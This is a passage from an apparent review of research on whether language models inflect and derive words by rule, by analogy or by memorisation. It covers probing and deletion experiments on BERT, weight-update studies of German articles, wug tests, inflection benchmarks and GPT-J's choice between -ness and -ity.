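Lasri and colleagues had already judged an intervention by its effect on the model's output, although they used BERT, which is now mainly of historical interest. They gave BERT sentences from Wikipedia with the verb hidden, such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", and checked whether it assigned "goes" a higher probability than "go".

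They then tried to delete grammatical number from the vectors. They trained a linear probe with weights θ to predict number, and removed the direction it used from every vector r:

r′ = (I − θθᵀ/|θ|²) r

After this step, θ·r′ is zero for every word, so the probe cannot distinguish singular from plural. Another probe might still find number in a different direction, so the researchers repeated the procedure until no linear probe could recover it.

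BERT then became worse at choosing the verb, most of all where the deletion had made number hardest to recover in later layers. BERT therefore used the information the probes had found.

The experiment also showed that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. Deleting the verbs' number directions from the noun did not hurt BERT's performance, and neither did deleting the nouns' directions at the hidden verb. A probe alone would have suggested that BERT had a single code for "plural", because one probe could predict number almost perfectly for nouns and verbs together, but that probe had learned both codes.

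Deleting number from the noun mattered only up to layer 8, and deleting it at the verb's position mattered only after layer 9, so by then the information had moved from the noun to the verb's position. Most of it moved indirectly, through other words. Accuracy fell by about 10% when Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun, but by up to about 40% when they stopped every word from attending to the noun.

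None of this shows how BERT identified *keys* as plural. It could have used a memorised list of plurals and then made the verb agree.

### German articles

The German word for "the" depends on the gender and case of its noun. In the singular there are 12 combinations but only six forms:

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
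| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, used these shared forms to test whether models choose an article by working out gender and case or by relying on memorised associations between articles and contexts. They studied six models with between 109 million and 3.2 billion parameters, four of them German and two multilingual. Their method changes the model's weights and not its vectors:

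1. Take a sentence with the article hidden, such as one that needs the nominative masculine *der*.
2. Calculate how each weight would have to change to make the model answer *die* instead of *der*.
3. Train a small network to compress many such calculations into a single number, and to turn that number back into an update for the model's weights. Include sentences with other genders and cases, for which the update should be zero.
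4. Apply the update, and measure how the probability of each article changes for every gender and case.

If the model relies on grammar, an update trained on one combination should affect only that combination and grammatically related ones. If it relies on the surface word, the update should also affect grammatically unrelated uses of the same article.

Drechsel and colleagues found a mixture. In GermanBERT, for example, they trained one update to replace *der* with *die* where *der* was genitive feminine. It raised the probability of *die* by 1.85 percentage points in that context, by 1.40 where *der* was dative feminine and by 0.66 where it was nominative masculine. In sentences without articles, the increase was only 0.18 points. Most updates changed probabilities by less than one point, because the researchers accepted only those that kept at least 99% of the model's general language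 performance.

They also compared the 1,000 weights that each update changed most. Updates for the same pair of articles but different genders or cases shared up to 75 to 90% of these weights on average, while a control group of updates with no article in common shared 38.9%. They conclude that a purely rule-based account is unlikely to suffice and that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

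The spillover has another possible explanation. A model could work out gender and case by rule and then use a shared final step to turn the result into *der* or *die*. An update to this step would affect every use of *der*, and updates for the same two articles would share many weights. The experiment does not distinguish this possibility from memorisation.

Drechsel and colleagues had to add a special classifier to the two models that read only from left to right, because the article comes before its noun. One of these, Llama, was the largest model and the only one that did not show the clearest sign of spillover. Larger models may memorise less, but the added classifier could also explain this result.

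### Inflecting words that do not exist

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko used invented words to test whether children had learned rules of inflection. A child saw a picture of a creature and heard "This is a wug", then saw two of them and had to complete "Now there are two ___". A child who answered "wugs" could not have memorised the plural. The wug test requires the speaker to produce the inflected form, unlike the tests in which a probe labels an invented word.

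*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) reports a written wug test of 160 people and six models. The test used 30 invented nouns in each of four languages, with 40 native speakers per language. People formed 84.8% of the plurals correctly in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral scored 100% in Spanish, and Mistral also scored 100% in English.

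The five newer models did significantly better than people in English and about as well in the other languages. BERT failed almost completely, answering with real words such as "tree" and "child". It probably failed because it fills a gap with a single item from its vocabulary, which contains no plurals of invented words. The BERT models in Haley's test did much better, but they only had to choose a verb to go with an invented noun.

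The newer models can inflect nouns they have never encountered, but the test does not show how they do it. Pantelidou and colleagues made the nouns by changing the first consonant of real ones, so *mucumber* comes from *cucumber* and *rospital* from *hospital*. A model could form *mucumbers* by copying the plural of *cucumber*. The instructions also included a solved example, *glorp* and *glorps*, which showed the regular English ending.

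One of the errors suggests copying. Some people and some models gave "sungi" as the plural of *sungus*, evidently because the plural of *fungus* is *fungi*. Pantelidou and colleagues marked this as wrong because the regular plural is *sunguses*.

Models did worst in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four languages. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better than a measure of grammatical complexity did. This suggests that the amount of training text matters more than grammatical complexity, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only four languages.

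Spanish verbs are a harder test. *Poner* ("to put") has an irregular stem in *pongo* ("I put") and in subjunctive forms such as *ponga* and *pongas*, but not in *pones* ("you put"). An earlier experiment tested 107 Spanish speakers on 15 invented verbs whose stems alternated in unfamiliar ways, such as *bus-* and *but-*. The participants saw two forms of each verb and had to produce a third. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares their answers with those of small networks trained specifically to inflect verbs. The networks learned the irregular pattern, but none extended it to the invented verbs as people did.

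### New lemmas in trained inflection systems

Researchers have been testing specialised inflection networks for longer than they have been giving language models wug tests. These networks receive a lemma and a set of grammatical features, such as *walk* and "past", and must produce *walked*. By 2020 the best were over 90% accurate on average across 90 languages, and many researchers considered the task nearly solved.

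Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2021) pointed out in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection* that the forms in the test sets were new, but most of their lemmas also appeared in the training data. The German noun *Kind* ("child") has the plural *Kinder*, and the *-er* can't be predicted from the noun. A system with *Kinder* in its training data can easily produce the dative plural *Kindern* by adding the regular *-n*. Without *Kinder*, it would have to guess the plural ending.

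They divided the data again with a lemma-disjoint split and retrained four systems. Accuracy, averaged over the 90 languages, was as follows (in percent):

| System | New forms | New lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpin | 90 | 76 |
| CULing | 88 | 63 |
| Baseline transformer | 90 | 53 |
| Baseline LSTM | 85 | 39 |
| Average | 88 | 58 |

Three of the systems had seemed almost equally good, but on new lemmas DeepSpin was 23 points better than the transformer.

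The average drop of 30 points is probably an overestimate. Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, note that holding out whole lemmas left about 29% fewer of them for training, so the systems had less to learn from as well as a harder test. When they tested familiar and new lemmas using the same training set, in 36 languages with plenty of data, average accuracy was 92.2% for familiar lemmas and 80.9% for new ones, a drop of 11 points.

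The missing lemmas explain only part of the difference. In a partial replication, Payne and Kodner estimate that the missing lemmas added about 2.5 points to the drop. Goldman and colleagues also included many languages with very little data. The median language in their study had 141 training lemmas, compared with 1,015 in the later study. As the number of training lemmas grew, accuracy improved on new lemmas but not on familiar ones.

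A system can also face a familiar lemma in an unfamiliar grammatical category. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, treat this as a separate kind of generalisation, and it has proved harder. Payne and Kodner report that every system in a 2022 competition scored between 32 and 79 points lower on categories missing from its training data. A system that has learned rules can still fail here, because the ending it needs may not appear in its training data. Nobody could work out the English ending *-ing* from *walks* and *walked*, but a Turkish form with several endings can often be built from endings that occur separately in other forms.

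### Rules and analogies

A model that inflects new words correctly has generalised, but it may not have used a rule. It could have compared each new word with similar stored words and inflected it in the same way, which linguists call analogy. By analogy with *sing* and *sang*, the invented verb *spling* would become *splang*, and English speakers often judge *splang* to be its past tense.

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, define the two accounts precisely. A rule states which words it applies to and what change it makes, and its output depends only on that description. Once a speaker has the rule "add *-ed*", there is no need to store *rotated*. Under analogy, the speaker keeps individual examples in memory, and the most similar ones determine the new form. For the English past tense, the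 simplest versions of the two accounts predict the following:

| Verb | Rule with stored exceptions | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| *walk*, common and regular | *walked*, built from *walk* | *walked*, from memory and similar verbs |
| *rotate*, less common and regular | *rotated*, as reliably as *walked* | *rotated*, but less reliably than *walked* |
| *sing*, irregular | *sang*, a stored exception | *sang*, from memory, with support from *rang* |
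| *plomp*, invented | *plomped* | *plomped*, because of *stomped* and *chomped* |
| *spling*, invented | *splinged* | often *splang*, because of *sang* and *rang* |

Most wug tests use words like *plomp*, for which rule-based and analogy-based accounts predict the same answer, so a perfect score doesn't favour either account. Even *spling* doesn't settle the question, because modern rule-based theories include narrow rules, such as one that changes *-ing* to *-ang* in certain verbs. A third account uses rules for regular forms and analogy for irregular ones.

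Hofmann and colleagues looked for a case where the predictions differ and found one in derivation, which makes new words, rather than in inflection. English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ness* or *-ity*. Adjectives in *-ish* regularly take *-ness* (*selfishness*) and those in *-able* usually take *-ity* (*availability*), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary.

They invented 50 adjectives of each kind and recorded which noun GPT-J considered more probable. GPT-J is an older language model, but its training text is public. This allowed them to train two much simpler programs on the relevant words from the same text, one that learns rules and one that works by analogy. Each program had one version that counted distinct words and another that counted every occurrence. The 2024 preprint of the study gives how often each program made the same choice as GPT-J (in percent):

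| Adjectives | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| *-ish* | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| *-ive* | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| *-ous* | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The regular adjectives cannot distinguish between the accounts. For the variable ones, analogy based on occurrences matches GPT-J best. Given the invented adjective *pepulative*, both versions of the rule program chose *pepulativity*, because the most reliable rule that fits the word adds *-ity* after *-tive*. GPT-J and the analogy program that counted occurrences both preferred *pepulativeness*, as similar real words would suggest, since *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text and *manipulativity* only 26 times.

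Analogy has a modest advantage. For *-ive*, it beats the better rule program by 2.6 points, which is not statistically significant, and even the best program's predictions differ from GPT-J's on about three in ten of the variable adjectives.

A second test used real words. If GPT-J formed *-ishness* nouns by rule, its preference for the existing noun over its alternative should be equally strong for common and rare nouns. Hofmann and colleagues compared nouns that occur more than 100 times in the training text with those that occur ten times or fewer. The preference was stronger for common nouns with every type of adjective, although the effect was smallest for the most regular types. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms none of these nouns by rule, which would also rule out the combined account.

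### The case for a rule

Even if GPT-J stores *selfishness*, it may not form new nouns by analogy. The frequency test assumes that a system with a rule does not also store what the rule produces. This assumption is standard in rule-based theories, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to hold for a network with billions of weights. GPT-J could store common forms and use a rule for the rest.

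English has no firm rule for choosing between *-ness* and *-ity* after *-ive* and *-ous*, which also favours analogy. Regular inflection is more like the *-ish* class, where the two programs matched GPT-J's choices equally often, so the result does not directly apply to regular forms such as *walked*.

The most direct evidence for a rule comes from the choice between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, trained a linear probe on the input vectors of three small models to separate words that follow "a" from words that follow "an". They trained it only on words whose first letter matched their first sound, such as *banana* and *apple*. The probe still classified nearly all the exceptions correctly, including *hour* and *university*. After they removed the single direction that the probe used, a new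 probe did no better than chance in cross-validation.

Kim and Lee then ran a wug test with invented vectors instead of invented spellings. They drew 500 random vectors that resembled those of real words, removed the "a/an" direction d from each, and added back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z̃ + αd

Here z̃ is the random vector without its component along d. The model received each vector as a new word in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___" and had to translate the sentence into English. As α increased, the model's preferred article changed from "a" to "an", although nothing else about the word had changed. Unlike the steering of *jumped*, this experiment measured the model's own output.

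In English, the model must choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. Kim and Lee found that the vector at that point already contains a prediction of the noun. Changing the "a/an" part of that prediction reversed up to 84–90% of article choices, depending on the model.

Similar interventions worked in Korean, Italian, French and Turkish. The Turkish case involves inflection, since the vowel in the ending for "in" or "at" depends on the noun, as in *evde* ("in the house") and *okulda* ("at school").

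This is close to the definition of a rule, because one property of the word is enough to change the outcome and the model cannot have stored anything about a random vector. Kim and Lee call the behaviour "rule-like" but do not claim that the models apply a symbolic rule. The choice between "a" and "an" is almost perfectly regular, so an analogy based only on the first sounds of words would give the same results.

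The experiment also does not rule out memorisation at an earlier step. The model may have learned separately, from the text around each word, that *hour* goes with "an" and *university* with "a", and stored this as the word's position along the shared direction. It would then use a general rule to get from position to article, but would have memorised the position of each familiar word.
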